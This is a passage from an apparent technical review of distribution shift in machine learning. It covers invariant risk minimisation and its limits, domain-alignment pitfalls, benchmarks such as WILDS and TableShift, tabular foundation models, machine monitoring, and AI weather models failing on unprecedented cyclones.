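where the noise is independent of the causes and has the same distribution in every environment. An outside change may alter any of the features and how they affect one another. As long as it leaves g and the noise alone, P(Y | direct causes) stays the same. This need not hold for indirect causes or for an incomplete set of direct ones. The month affects ice-cream sales through the temperature, for example, so a cold July breaks the relation between month and sales.

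Peters and colleagues also use the argument in reverse, to find causes. Given records from several environments, their method tests every subset of the features and discards those whose relation to the outcome differs between environments. It keeps only the features that appear in all the remaining subsets. Suppose a second park is warmer and has too few bins. Sales differ between the parks, so the empty subset fails. The relation between wrappers and sales also differs, with or without temperature, so the only subset that passes is temperature by itself. With high probability the method selects only real causes, but it selects nothing if the environments are identical, because every subset then passes, including the empty one.

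### When the mechanism itself changes

If the ice-cream maker doubles its price, people may buy only 120 ice creams on a day of 20 degrees. The estimate from temperature would then be 80 too high, while the estimate from wrappers would still be right, because the number of wrappers still depends on sales in the same way. A cause is therefore not always the safer feature. Its relation to the outcome survives changes in the inputs and in how the outcome affects other features, but not a change in what produces the outcome.

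Peters and colleagues assume that such changes do not occur, but they do in several cases from earlier sections. A new bankruptcy law changes which borrowers default, a goalkeeper's learning changes which shots succeed, and in the Lucas critique a new policy changes how households respond to their income. The ice-cream maker could add the price as a feature, but this would help only if its old records included different prices.

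### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing every subset of features is impossible for photographs, which have hundreds of thousands of pixels, none of which causes anything by itself. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a way for a network to learn stable features from raw data. The records have to come in separate groups, such as different hospitals or years, which serve as training environments. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features φ for which one last layer w is the best possible in every training environment e:

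minimise Σ Rₑ(w∘φ) over φ and w,

subject to Rₑ(w∘φ) ≤ Rₑ(w′∘φ) for every e and every other last layer w′.

Here w∘φ means applying the last layer to the features. If all the wrappers end up in the bins in one park and half do in another, the best multiplier for the wrapper count is about 1 in the first park and 2 in the second. No single last layer is best in both, so the wrapper count does not meet the condition. Temperature does, because its best multiplier is 10 in both parks.

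The condition is hard to enforce because it contains a separate minimisation for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty, in a version they call IRMv1:

minimise Σ [Rₑ(φ) + λ × slopeₑ²].

In this version φ produces the final output itself. The slope is the rate at which multiplying all the outputs by a number slightly above 1 would change the risk in environment e. If rescaling would improve the outputs in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the penalty rises. The weight of the penalty is λ, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

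The researchers tested IRM on coloured handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but they flipped 25 per cent of the labels, so a classifier that used only the digit's shape could be right at most 75 per cent of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green, with the colour matching the label in 80 per cent of the images in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other, and 10 per cent in the test environment. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

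| Predictor | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Colour alone (calculated) | 85 | 10 |
| Shape alone (calculated) | 75 | 75 |

IRM lowered training accuracy by 17 points and raised test accuracy by 50. Its accuracy came close to that of the network trained only on grey images, although its training did not specify that colour was the unreliable feature.

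The network could learn this only because colour was more reliable in one training environment than in the other. If the figure had been 85 per cent in both, colour would have been indistinguishable from a stable feature. Pooling and shuffling records from different sources, as the makers of MNIST did, therefore destroys the information IRM relies on.

The practical version, IRMv1, also has weaknesses. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) repeats the experiment with colour stable and shape unstable, and finds that IRMv1 fails most clearly in this setup.

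### How many environments IRM needs

With few environments, unstable features can combine into something that looks stable. Suppose that in scans from two hospitals, a pen mark and a certain brightness each point to illness, and that half the patients at each hospital are ill. At the first hospital, the mark agrees with the diagnosis in 90 per cent of cases and the brightness in 80 per cent. At the second, the figures are swapped. IRM would reject either feature alone. But if their errors are independent, the number of features that point to illness (none, one or both) has exactly the same relation to the diagnosis at both hospitals.

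A predictor that uses this number and guesses when the features disagree is right in 85 per cent of cases. A truly stable feature that is right in 75 per cent is less accurate, so IRM would accept the combination. At a new hospital where the mark and the brightness are each right in 20 per cent of cases, the predictor is also right in 20 per cent.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that IRM's success can depend on the number of training environments. The proof assumes unlimited data from each environment and normally distributed features, some stable and some not. If the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best stable predictor when there are more training environments than unstable features. When there are as many environments as unstable features or fewer, IRM relies on unstable features, and a predictor that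 uses only those features can achieve a lower training error than the best stable one.

The coloured digits are a favourable case because they have two training environments and only one unstable feature. Real images can differ in hundreds of ways, and few datasets come from hundreds of distinct environments. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem for the linear case also requires more environments as the number of inputs grows. They called this requirement pessimistic and noted that two environments had often been enough in their experiments.

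Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, for nonlinear mixtures, there exists a predictor that meets IRM's penalised objective almost perfectly and behaves like the best stable predictor on the training data. But in environments far enough from those in training, it gives nearly the same answers as a predictor trained in the ordinary way. If the relation between the unstable features and the outcome reverses there, its accuracy is close to zero. Training might not produce this predictor in practice, but its existence means that a low value of the objective does not guarantee stable features.

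### When features look alike but mean different things

Another group of methods, such as the adversarial training that brought no improvement on the satellite images, makes the features of old and new inputs look alike without using labels from the new environment. This reduces the divergence in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show how this can go wrong with a single input x:

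- Old inputs spread evenly from −1 to 0, and the label is 1 if x is above −½.
- New inputs spread evenly from 1 to 2, and the label is 1 if x is below 1½.

The rule that assigns label 1 to inputs between −½ and 1½, and 0 to all others, is perfect in both environments. Suppose a network learns the feature z = x + 1 for old inputs and z = x − 1 for new ones. Both sets of features are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so they have the same distribution. But the label is 1 when z is above ½ in the old environment and when z is below ½ in the new one. Any label a rule assigns to a given z is therefore right in one environment and wrong in the other, so the rule's two error rates always add up to 100 per cent, and a predictor that is perfect on the old data is wrong on every new case.

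The network could instead have learned z = 2 − x for the new inputs. These features are also spread evenly from 0 to 1, and with them the rule "1 if z is above ½" is perfect in both environments. Both choices of features align the inputs completely and allow zero error on the old data, so without labels from the new environment there is no basis for choosing the one that works.

In this example, half the cases have label 1 in both environments. Zhao and colleagues also prove that aligned features cause errors whenever the frequency of the outcome changes. Suppose 10 per cent of patients at an old clinic have flu and 50 per cent at a new one do, and a network has learned features whose distribution is the same at both clinics. Any rule that uses these features then diagnoses flu in the same share of patients, q per cent, at both clinics. It is wrong for at least |q − 10| per cent of patients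 at the old clinic and |q − 50| per cent at the new one, which add up to at least 40 whatever q is. A rule that makes no errors at the old clinic is therefore wrong for at least 40 per cent of patients at the new one.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods that align the features of old and new data are "fundamentally flawed" when outcome frequencies differ between the two. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives examples where ordinary training on the old data alone does better than alignment, and argues that full alignment is too strict when old and new inputs only partly overlap.

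Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a stable feature can have a different distribution in each environment. Temperature predicts ice-cream sales well in both parks although one park is warmer, but a method that required identical distributions would discard it.

### Tests on many datasets

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had co-written the IRM paper, soon tested such methods more widely. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), they built DomainBed, a test suite with seven datasets, each drawn from several environments. They compared nine algorithms and found that ordinary training, when carefully implemented, matched the best results on all the datasets.

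They also argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings, such as λ in IRM. With the coloured digits, a practitioner who chose λ by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments would set it to zero, because ordinary training scores 87 per cent there and IRM scores 71. Choosing λ by accuracy in the test environment requires labels from that environment, which IRM is meant to work without.

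Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets with shifts that occur in real use, such as new hospitals, cameras and countries. They took care to measure how much each shift reduces accuracy. The usual comparison, between held-out old data and new data, can overstate the loss because the new cases may simply be harder. In their wheat images, for instance, the task is to find each ear of wheat, which is harder where the plants grow close together, so even a predictor trained on such fields would make more mistakes than one working on sparser fields.

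Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues therefore trained one predictor on old data only and another on a mixture of old and new data, then tested both on the same new cases. They used the simpler comparison for the animal photographs and the program code, because the many old and new cameras or code collections were roughly interchangeable. They also used it for the tissue scans. For comments and reviews, they compared the average score with the score for the worst-served groups or users.

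The table shows nine of the datasets. The scores measure different things, but higher is always better. CORAL penalises differences in the features' means and covariances between environments, so it is the kind of method that Zhao and colleagues criticised.

| Task and change | Comparison | Comparison score | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species, new cameras | Old cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
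| Tumours in tissue scans, new hospital | Old hospitals | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Genetic changes in cells, new batches | Trained on new batches too | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Effects of molecules, new structures | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Land use, later years, worst region | Trained on later years too | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
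| Wealth from satellite images, new countries | Trained on new countries too | 60 | 45 | 44 | 43 | 39 |
| Reviews by new users, worst tenth | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Completing program code, new projects | Old projects | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

IRM did worse than ordinary training on every dataset except the toxic comments, sometimes by a wide margin. All three methods helped on the comments because the worst-performing group was a small minority in the training data and the methods gave it more weight. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains from CORAL and IRM to this extra weight rather than to the penalty.

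The predictors trained on mixed data give some support to the third premise, because a single network could do well on both old and new cases. This does not prove that the relation was stable, since a network may recognise which country a satellite image shows and apply a different rule for each country. Koh and colleagues also left several real shifts out of their benchmark, including driving scenes from new places and restaurant reviews by new users, because ordinary predictors lost little accuracy on them.

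Methods designed for stability may have done no better than ordinary training because the relation was often stable already. In a dialogue at the end of their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that people label photographs by looking at them, so the label comes from the image and should be the same in any environment. The relation is less likely to be stable when the label comes from elsewhere, as when a network predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray. This idea fits Liu and colleagues' finding that concept shift dominated in census and traffic records, where no one derives the outcome from the inputs.

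*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers another explanation, that the penalties may raise the training error, which could reduce accuracy on both old and new data. It proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible while keeping the training error at its minimum. This could help when many predictors fit the old data equally well, but not with the coloured digits, because the predictor with the lowest training error has to use the colour.

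Both comparisons are now mainly of historical interest. The networks in WILDS, such as ResNets for images and DistilBERT for text, are small by 2026 standards, and the methods date from 2020 or earlier. The results show that IRM and its early rivals did not produce stable predictors on realistic data, but not whether later methods do.

### A relation that disappeared between two measurements

In a recent genetics study, the relation between feature and outcome vanished. In *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied Cas13d, an enzyme that researchers use to cut chosen RNA molecules, in human cells. Nobody had directly measured how well the enzyme worked on each molecule, so the team used an indirect label (weak supervision), which was the change in each molecule's response between Day 2 and Day 7 in one cell line.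 They calculated this label once and used it in every test.

The features were the abundance of each of about 252,000 RNA molecules and its rank within the sample. The table gives the results for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means worse than that.

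| Training data | Test data | R² | Rank correlation of forecast and label | R² with recalculated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | Day 2, same cell line | 0.356 | 0.442 | 0.051 |
| Day 2, other cell line | Day 2 | 0.331 | 0.399 | −0.227 |
| Day 2 | Day 7, same cell line | −0.145 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

The predictor transferred fairly well between cell lines but not from Day 2 to Day 7. More flexible models failed too, with an R² of −0.155 for XGBoost and −0.322 for a random forest.

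The predictor failed on Day 7 because abundance was no longer correlated with the label. On Day 2, more abundant molecules tended to have lower labels, with a rank correlation of −0.468 in the main cell line and −0.282 in the other. On Day 7 the correlation was −0.001. Each molecule had the same label throughout, but the relation the predictor had learned between abundance and label was gone, and giving abundance a different weight could not restore it. Shoeibi and colleagues recommend comparing such correlations before using a predictor in a new setting. The comparison takes little computation and no retraining, but it does require at least indirect labels for that setting.

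The change may come from measurement rather than biology. The label is the Day 7 value minus the Day 2 value, so a Day 2 measurement that is too high by chance makes the label too low. If the Day 2 values were the Day 7 values plus unrelated noise, the label would correlate negatively with Day 2 abundance and not at all with Day 7 abundance, which is the pattern the team found. According to the study's list of data sources, the laboratory method also changed, from sequencing messenger RNA in both Day 2 samples to sequencing total RNA in the Day 7 sample.

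The recalculated labels, which were built from a separate set of molecules, weaken the contrast between time and place. With these labels, the predictor did worst on the other cell line, and even on Day 2 of the same cell line it explained only 5 per cent of the variation. Shoeibi and colleagues nevertheless write that the overall pattern stayed the same. They also report no margins of error. The study is a good example of how a change in P(Y|X) appears in data, but weak evidence that relations survive a change of place better than the passage of time.

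The team tried to fix this by adding features that indicated each sample's cell line and day. The results were identical to three decimal places, with R² on Day 7 still at −0.145. The predictor couldn't learn anything from these features because all the training data in each test came from a single cell line on a single day, so their values were the same in every training example. Like IRM, such features can help only if the training data cover several environments that differ in the relevant way.

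## Learned and hand-chosen features compared on the same shifts

The fourth premise of the argument for learned features is that hand-chosen features do worse after the same change. A network that loses 10 points of accuracy may still be the better choice if a model with hand-chosen features would have lost 20. Most of the image experiments compared networks with other networks, so they could test the first three premises but not this one.

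### What a fair comparison requires

Suppose a security company wants to compare two malware detectors. One uses program properties chosen by analysts, and the other is a network that extracts features from the raw file. The company should train both on the same files and test both on the same later ones. If it shuffled files from all years before splitting them, each detector would train on close relatives of the programs in its test, and the one that memorises better could score higher. Malware authors also adapt to whichever detector the company already uses, so the later files are an easier test for the other one.

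The right split between training and test data depends on what the predictor is for. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for predictions from tables, gives the example of two people with the same card transaction records. One looks for past frauds to investigate, so a random split is suitable. The other wants to stop new frauds as they happen, so has to test on later transactions. A predictor for use in new hospitals or countries needs a grouped split, which keeps all the records from each hospital or country on the same side.

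Both predictors also need equal tuning. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) found that even the choice of validation data, which is used to compare settings, can change the ranking of methods. All test cases in their benchmark come later than the training cases. When they followed the usual procedure and reserved the latest records before the test period for validation, networks that predict by looking up similar past cases fell behind tree-based methods. When they drew the validation records at random instead, performance improved, most of all for the look-up networks, partly because the latest records, which most resemble the test period, became available for training. But the random split gave less stable results, so they designed a split by time that performs about as well and varies less.

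A comparison should report both accuracy after the shift and how far it fell. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, trained predictors of whether an employed adult earns at least $56,000 and tested them on people from a different region. The accuracy of a network with adversarial training (DANN) fell by 0.3 points, from 81.5 to 81.2 per cent. The accuracy of CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, fell by 1.8 points, from 83.2 to 81.4 per cent. The network was no more accurate than CatBoost in the new region, even though its accuracy fell by only a sixth as much.

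Foundation models are pretrained on broad data for use on many tasks, and that data should also end before the test period. The RoBERTa tests on research papers did not meet this condition. An analyst who chooses features today for a test on 2020 data has a similar advantage, because people now know which features would have mattered then.

### Trees and networks on the same tables

On tabular data, the main alternatives to neural networks are boosted decision trees such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Each tree applies a series of tests to the columns, such as whether income is above $40,000, and adds a small correction to the forecast of the trees before it. A neural network first computes new features from the columns, then uses them to make its forecast. People chose the columns in both cases, so comparing the two methods shows only whether it helps to learn further features from those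 columns.

Which approach is safer depends on the change. Suppose the ice-cream maker sells about 300 ice creams at 30 degrees, the highest temperature in its records. Then a heatwave brings 38 degrees. A tree gives the same forecast for every temperature above its highest threshold, so it predicts about 300. A network may continue the upward trend and predict about 380. The network is right if people keep buying more ice cream as it gets hotter, but the tree is closer if they stay at home.

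TableShift contains 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from finance, health, education and public policy. In each, the new environment is a group left out of the training data, such as another region, a different type of hospital insurance or a higher level of poverty. Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods on the same splits. They gave each method 100 tuning trials and chose settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training groups. Because the splits are by group, the results are weak evidence about sudden changes over time.

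The task selection put tree-based methods at a disadvantage. Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks on which well-tuned standard methods lost a significant amount of accuracy. Where there was no obvious way to divide the data, they chose the division on which their tree-based methods lost the most. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of seven methods over the 13 tasks that all of them completed. The last column leaves out HELOC, a task about the repayment of home-equity loans.

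| Method | Type | Old environment | New environment | New environment, without HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | Trees | 85.7 | 77.6 | 79.3 |
| LightGBM | Trees | 84.7 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| XGBoost | Trees | 85.5 | 75.4 | 78.1 |
| FT-Transformer | Network | 85.5 | 76.1 | 78.9 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Network | 85.4 | 76.1 | 78.0 |
| SAINT | Network | 85.6 | 75.7 | 78.4 |
| ResNet | Network | 85.4 | 75.6 | 78.4 |

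Two tree methods had the smallest and largest falls, CatBoost at 8.1 points and XGBoost at 10.1, with all the networks in between. CatBoost is the most accurate in the new environment, but most of its lead over the best networks comes from HELOC.

On HELOC, 8 of the 12 methods that Gardner and colleagues ran had the same accuracy, 74.5 per cent on old cases and 43.1 per cent on new ones. A predictor that answers "no" for everyone would get the same scores, because the share of "yes" cases rises from 25.5 to 56.9 per cent. XGBoost was among the eight, so the failure was not limited to neural networks. In the task of predicting high lead levels in children's blood, the scores of all the methods also match a constant "no", at 97.1 and 92.0 per cent. On such tasks, the fall in accuracy measures only how much the frequency of the outcome changed. This probably explains part of the 0.71 correlation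 the study found between the fall in accuracy and the change in outcome frequency.

Results on individual tasks favour trees slightly more than the averages do. In the new environment, the best of six standard networks never beat the best tree method by more than 0.6 points, while the best tree method led by at least 2.6 points on four tasks. The trees' largest lead was in predicting how long patients stay in intensive care, where CatBoost was right in 67.4 per cent of new cases. The multilayer perceptron was right in 54.4 per cent, again the same score as giving one answer for every case. It was already 11 points behind CatBoost on old cases, so the shift did not cause its weakness. The records had so many columns that even a single layer of SAINT would have needed more than 13 billion weights.

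Most of these scores come from a single run of the tuning procedure. When Gardner and colleagues repeated it with other random seeds on a task about colleges, FT-Transformer's accuracy in the new environment ranged from 83.0 to 85.9 per cent. A lead of a point or two on one task could therefore be due to the random seed. CatBoost's lead on that task is more credible, since its three runs all scored between 87.9 and 88.5 per cent.

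Tree-based models had no advantage over ordinary neural networks on Wild-Tab, a benchmark of three large datasets with numerical outcomes, according to the review of earlier work in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024).

### Foundation models for tables

The networks in TableShift learned their features from the records of one task, whereas TabPFN, a family of foundation models for tabular data, is pretrained on synthetic tables. A program draws a random network of causes and effects, generates a table from it, picks one variable as the outcome and hides its value in some rows. The model learns to predict the hidden values from the rest of the table. After millions of these exercises, it can take a real table with known outcomes and predict the outcomes for new rows in one pass, without changing its weights.

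Helli and colleagues used this approach to prepare a model for change. In their synthetic tables, a second random network varies the strength of some causal links over time. The model can then learn to recognise how the relation in a table is changing and extrapolate that change. On later periods from 18 datasets, its average accuracy was 74.4 per cent, compared with 68.8 per cent for the best of the other models tested, which included XGBoost, CatBoost and the original TabPFN.

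This is the best result for learned features on tabular data in any of these comparisons, but eight of the 18 datasets were artificial, and the model's developers ran the test. The method also depends on a change that has already begun in the training data. For example, if a lender's self-employed customers have defaulted slightly more often each year, the model can extend that trend, but records from before a sudden lockdown contain no such trend to extend.

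*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on three of the TableShift datasets. It reports that AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, although its summary of the gaps also includes a few slight improvements. AUROC fell most when the models were applied to children from households with a different level of poverty than in the training data. Models that did better on old data also tended to do better on new data.

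The study does not show whether a tree would have lost more, because Loza and colleagues ran no trees. The 2023 tree results from Gardner and colleagues cannot be used to settle this. They are reported as accuracy, which collapses on HELOC when the frequency of the outcome changes, whereas AUROC measures only how well a model ranks cases. The training data also differ in size, with 37,548 rows for predicting who votes in the newer study and 4,159 in the older one. The fourth premise compares learned predictors with something else, so results for nine learned predictors alone cannot establish it, however complete they are.

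Loza and colleagues also conclude that pretraining on real tables brings no extra robustness. This is hard to assess because they count TabFM, a Google Research model, among the models pretrained on real data, but also describe it as trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets.

*Beyond IID* comes closer to a fair comparison. It selected 142 of 1,128 datasets and split them at random, by time or by group, depending on how the predictions would be used. It compared three foundation models with eight other methods, including boosted trees and networks trained from scratch. The foundation models ran without tuning on each task, while the others ran both with default settings and tuned. On tables with up to 100,000 training rows, the foundation models were the best on small datasets and random splits and remained competitive on splits by time. The other methods were better on splits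 by group.

The researchers include employees of Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, so they had little reason to exaggerate the weakness on grouped data. The result for tables with more than 100,000 rows is less informative, because two of the three foundation models did not run on them and were given the score of an untuned random forest. The benchmark ranks methods by Elo rating, which reflects how often one method beats another, so it does not show how many points each method lost through a shift. The random, temporal and grouped splits also use different datasets.

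The result on grouped data is also not a clean comparison of learned and hand-chosen features, because the older methods include neural networks, which learn features too. It suggests only that broad pretraining on tables did not make the models better at predicting for a new hospital or country. Newer versions may do better. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report by the model's developers, ranks the model best on average across four large datasets split by time, but four datasets are too few to settle the question.

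Cai and Ye offer one explanation for why networks struggle with changes over time. They examined the features in the deeper layers of several networks and found that trends and seasonal patterns, clearly visible in the raw data, had gradually faded. Predictions improved when Cai and Ye supplied the date in a form that made such patterns easy to learn, in effect adding by hand a feature that the networks had failed to extract.

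### Monitoring machines for faults

Factories use sensors to detect wear before a machine breaks down. The raw input is a long series of measurements, such as vibration, pressure or sound, which gives a network much more data to learn from than a table with 20 columns. Engineers traditionally summarize these signals with hand-designed features, such as the average, the spread and the strongest frequencies.

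Goodarzi, Schütze and Schneider (2025), in *Domain shifts in industrial condition monitoring*, compared the two approaches on seven tasks. For the traditional approach, they used a program that tried all 70 combinations of seven ways to extract features, five ways to select among them and two classifiers. For the learned approach, they trained four types of network from scratch on the raw signal, with up to 100 tuning trials for each type and at most a minute of training per trial. The datasets contain between 684 and 11,666 recordings.

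They then tested every method on a random split, and again on all the recordings made under one condition, which they had left out of training. For a hydraulic system, the conditions were a cooler working at 3, 20 or 100 per cent of capacity, so a predictor might be trained on the first two and tested on the third.

With random splits, nearly every method was almost perfect on five of the seven tasks. When a whole condition was missing from training, only a few methods remained almost perfect, and only on two tasks. The traditional features did better than the networks on four of the seven tasks and were close behind on the others. The detailed results list three of those wins, on both hydraulic tasks and a task about damage to carbon-fibre plates, and three close second places. The fourth win must therefore be on the remaining task, where no method worked, so the count of four slightly overstates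 the traditional features' advantage.

That task was to judge the wear of an electromechanical axis from the sound it makes. There were five levels of wear, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. When the methods were trained on three devices and tested on a fourth, their accuracy was close to that. Three devices may be too few to distinguish the sound of wear from the sound of a particular machine, whether the features are learned or chosen by hand.

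Hand-designed features did not guarantee good accuracy. When the cooler was in a condition not in the training data, the best combination of features and classifier recognised the state of a hydraulic valve with 97 per cent accuracy, but the worst was about 60 percentage points lower. For each task, the comparison with the networks uses the best of the 70 combinations. If the researchers chose it by its score on the unseen condition, the comparison overstates how well the traditional approach would work in practice, because a factory would not have that score in advance.

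The valve task shows why a few good features can keep working after conditions change. The best combination used only four features. Goodarzi and colleagues traced these back to the raw signal and found that they described the moment when the valve's switching causes the first drop in pressure. Later changes in the signal come from the machine's programmed cycle. Measurements from the moment of switching formed a separate cluster for each cooler setting, but the valve's states remained distinguishable.

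The researchers also covered parts of the signal to see which ones affected the best network's output, and found that the output depended mostly on the same moment. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they had adjusted the size of the covered part with the correct answer in mind.

In the study, hand-chosen features had a modest advantage when data were scarce. Goodarzi and colleagues did not pretrain the networks, and they used different procedures to tune the two approaches. A network pretrained on recordings from thousands of machines might do much better on a new device, but they did not test one.

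### Learned features for economic crises

Economists want to recognise the conditions that precede a crisis, but each crisis differs from earlier ones. *unFEAR* (Chan-Lau and Wang, 2020), an International Monetary Fund working paper, uses a network to extract features of an economy and then group similar situations. The data consist of 1,688 observations, each covering one of 34 countries in one year between 1970 and 2018. People chose the 75 input variables, which include growth, debt, house prices and bank finances. An observation counted as a crisis case if a crisis followed two years later.

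The method uses autoencoders in three of its four main steps:

1. An autoencoder fills in missing values, using the other variables for the same country and year.
2. A second autoencoder compresses each observation to five numbers. Chan-Lau and Wang keep only what it fails to reconstruct, because the compressed part mostly reflects the period an observation comes from.
3. An algorithm called SMOTE adds artificial crisis cases that resemble the real ones, since only about 10 per cent of the observations are crises.
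4. A last autoencoder learns features that both describe the data and fall into separate clusters.

The last step minimises

reconstruction error + λ × clustering error,

where the clustering error is small if each observation lies close to the centre of one cluster and far from the others. The weight λ determines how much the method sacrifices accurate reconstruction for clear clusters.

Chan-Lau and Wang chose nine clusters, which they interpret as economic regimes. A crisis followed 2 and 6 per cent of the real observations in the two largest clusters, and between 30 and 100 per cent in the other seven. They take a country's risk to be the crisis rate of the cluster it currently belongs to.

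These rates come from the same data that produced the clusters. Chan-Lau and Wang write that a method without labels does not need separate training and test sets, and they did not try to predict any later crisis. But the third step did use labels, because SMOTE generates artificial crises from the observations labeled as crises. The artificial points form dense groups around the real crises, so it is not surprising that the final clusters separate crises from calm years.

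The cluster with a crisis rate of 100 per cent contains only five recorded crises, four of them from 2008. It may represent a recurring type of danger or just describe the global financial crisis. To find out, someone would have to fit every step, including the treatment of missing values, on data up to, say, 2005, and then assign the next few years to the clusters. The input variables would also need care, because some are Hodrick-Prescott trends, which in their usual form use data from later years to calculate the trend for an earlier one.

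Such a test would address the second and third premises. Testing the fourth would also require a comparison model, such as a simple regression on debt and credit growth fitted to the same years. Chan-Lau and Wang did not include one, so their study gives no evidence that learned features forecast crises better than features economists choose.

### Rich inputs and broad pretraining

Gardner and colleagues point out that tables usually contain features that people have already extracted from richer data. A column may hold the number of purchases a customer made, whereas the original records show when each purchase happened. A network that receives only the number has therefore lost much of its potential advantage before training starts.

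Sensor signals contain much more information than such tables, but machine monitoring may need only a small part of it. Goodarzi and colleagues note that the task is often just to separate healthy machines from faulty ones, whereas ImageNet has 1,000 categories. Nobody could write down everything that distinguishes 1,000 kinds of object, but an engineer can plausibly find 20 good features, and 44 per cent of the study's best traditional models used fewer than that.

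The breadth of pretraining also matters. CLIP was trained on photographs and drawings of the real world, whereas TabPFN was trained on synthetic tables, which can teach a model how columns tend to relate but not that a lockdown closes restaurants. The attempt to use a language model to turn census rows into features is one way to add such knowledge.

Learned features should therefore have the greatest advantage over hand-chosen ones where the raw records are rich, the pretraining covers many real situations and the relevant features are too numerous to list. None of the tabular, industrial or economic comparisons both meets these three conditions and includes a well-tuned model that uses hand-chosen features from the same raw records. Their results are evidence against a general advantage for learned features on small or already processed data, but they do not show whether learned features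 do better when all three conditions hold.

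## Weather forecasting as a test of events missing from the record

When a predictor fails in a lockdown or a financial crisis, it is hard to tell whether the old records lacked comparable cases or the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. Weather forecasting helps separate these causes because air obeys the same physical laws every year and hurricanes don't respond to forecasts. An unprecedented storm is therefore mainly a problem of missing support, meaning that the old data contain no similar inputs.

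AI weather models are deep networks that learn from decades of gridded data, usually ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They compute the next state of the atmosphere from the current one,

x(t + Δt) = M(x(t), θ),

where x(t) contains quantities such as wind, temperature and pressure at every grid point, θ stands for the network's weights, and Δt is typically 6 or 12 hours. Feeding the output back in as input extends the forecast to several days. The network has to derive its own features, because nobody gives it the equations of motion.

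Traditional forecasting models solve the equations of atmospheric physics numerically, so they can in principle produce a storm stronger than any on record. Researchers can compare learned models against these models, which rely much less on past examples. They can also remove a class of storms from the training data and retrain a learned model, so they know exactly what the data lacked.

The separation is imperfect because ERA5's grid points are about 25 km apart. That spacing leaves out much of a hurricane's core, and two storms that look alike on the grid can develop differently. But this is a much smaller problem than a new bankruptcy law is for a lender.

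### Deleting the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion experiment with FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an extreme event physically possible but absent from the record. Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, are rated from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centres.

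The full training set covered 1979 to 2015. Sun and colleagues removed the strong storms by deleting every global snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly corresponds to a storm of Category 3 or above. This removed a quarter of the data. A control version left out a random quarter instead but kept all the strong storms. Two more versions each left out only the strong storms of one ocean basin. They trained five networks on each of the five datasets and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

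| Snapshots removed from training | Approximate share of the data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random ones without strong storms | 25% | About the same |
| All with strong tropical storms | 25% | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Those with strong storms in the Western Pacific | 13% | Below 970 hPa for many Pacific storms |
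| Those with strong storms in the North Atlantic | 2% | Below 970 hPa for many Atlantic storms |

The experiment counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure fell below 970 hPa. Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in a day in 2023, and almost all the forecasts from the full and control versions showed it reaching Category 5, about a day late. Every forecast from the version without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first and then strengthening slowly, with its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. People relying on those forecasts would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm.

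The same happened across the 20 storms. If the forecast began while a storm was still weak, the network trained without strong storms did reasonably well for about a day, until the pressure approached the lowest values in its training data. If the pressure was already below those values when the forecast began, the network predicted that the storm would weaken.

The usual scores did not show this. The network trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of Category 5 storms.

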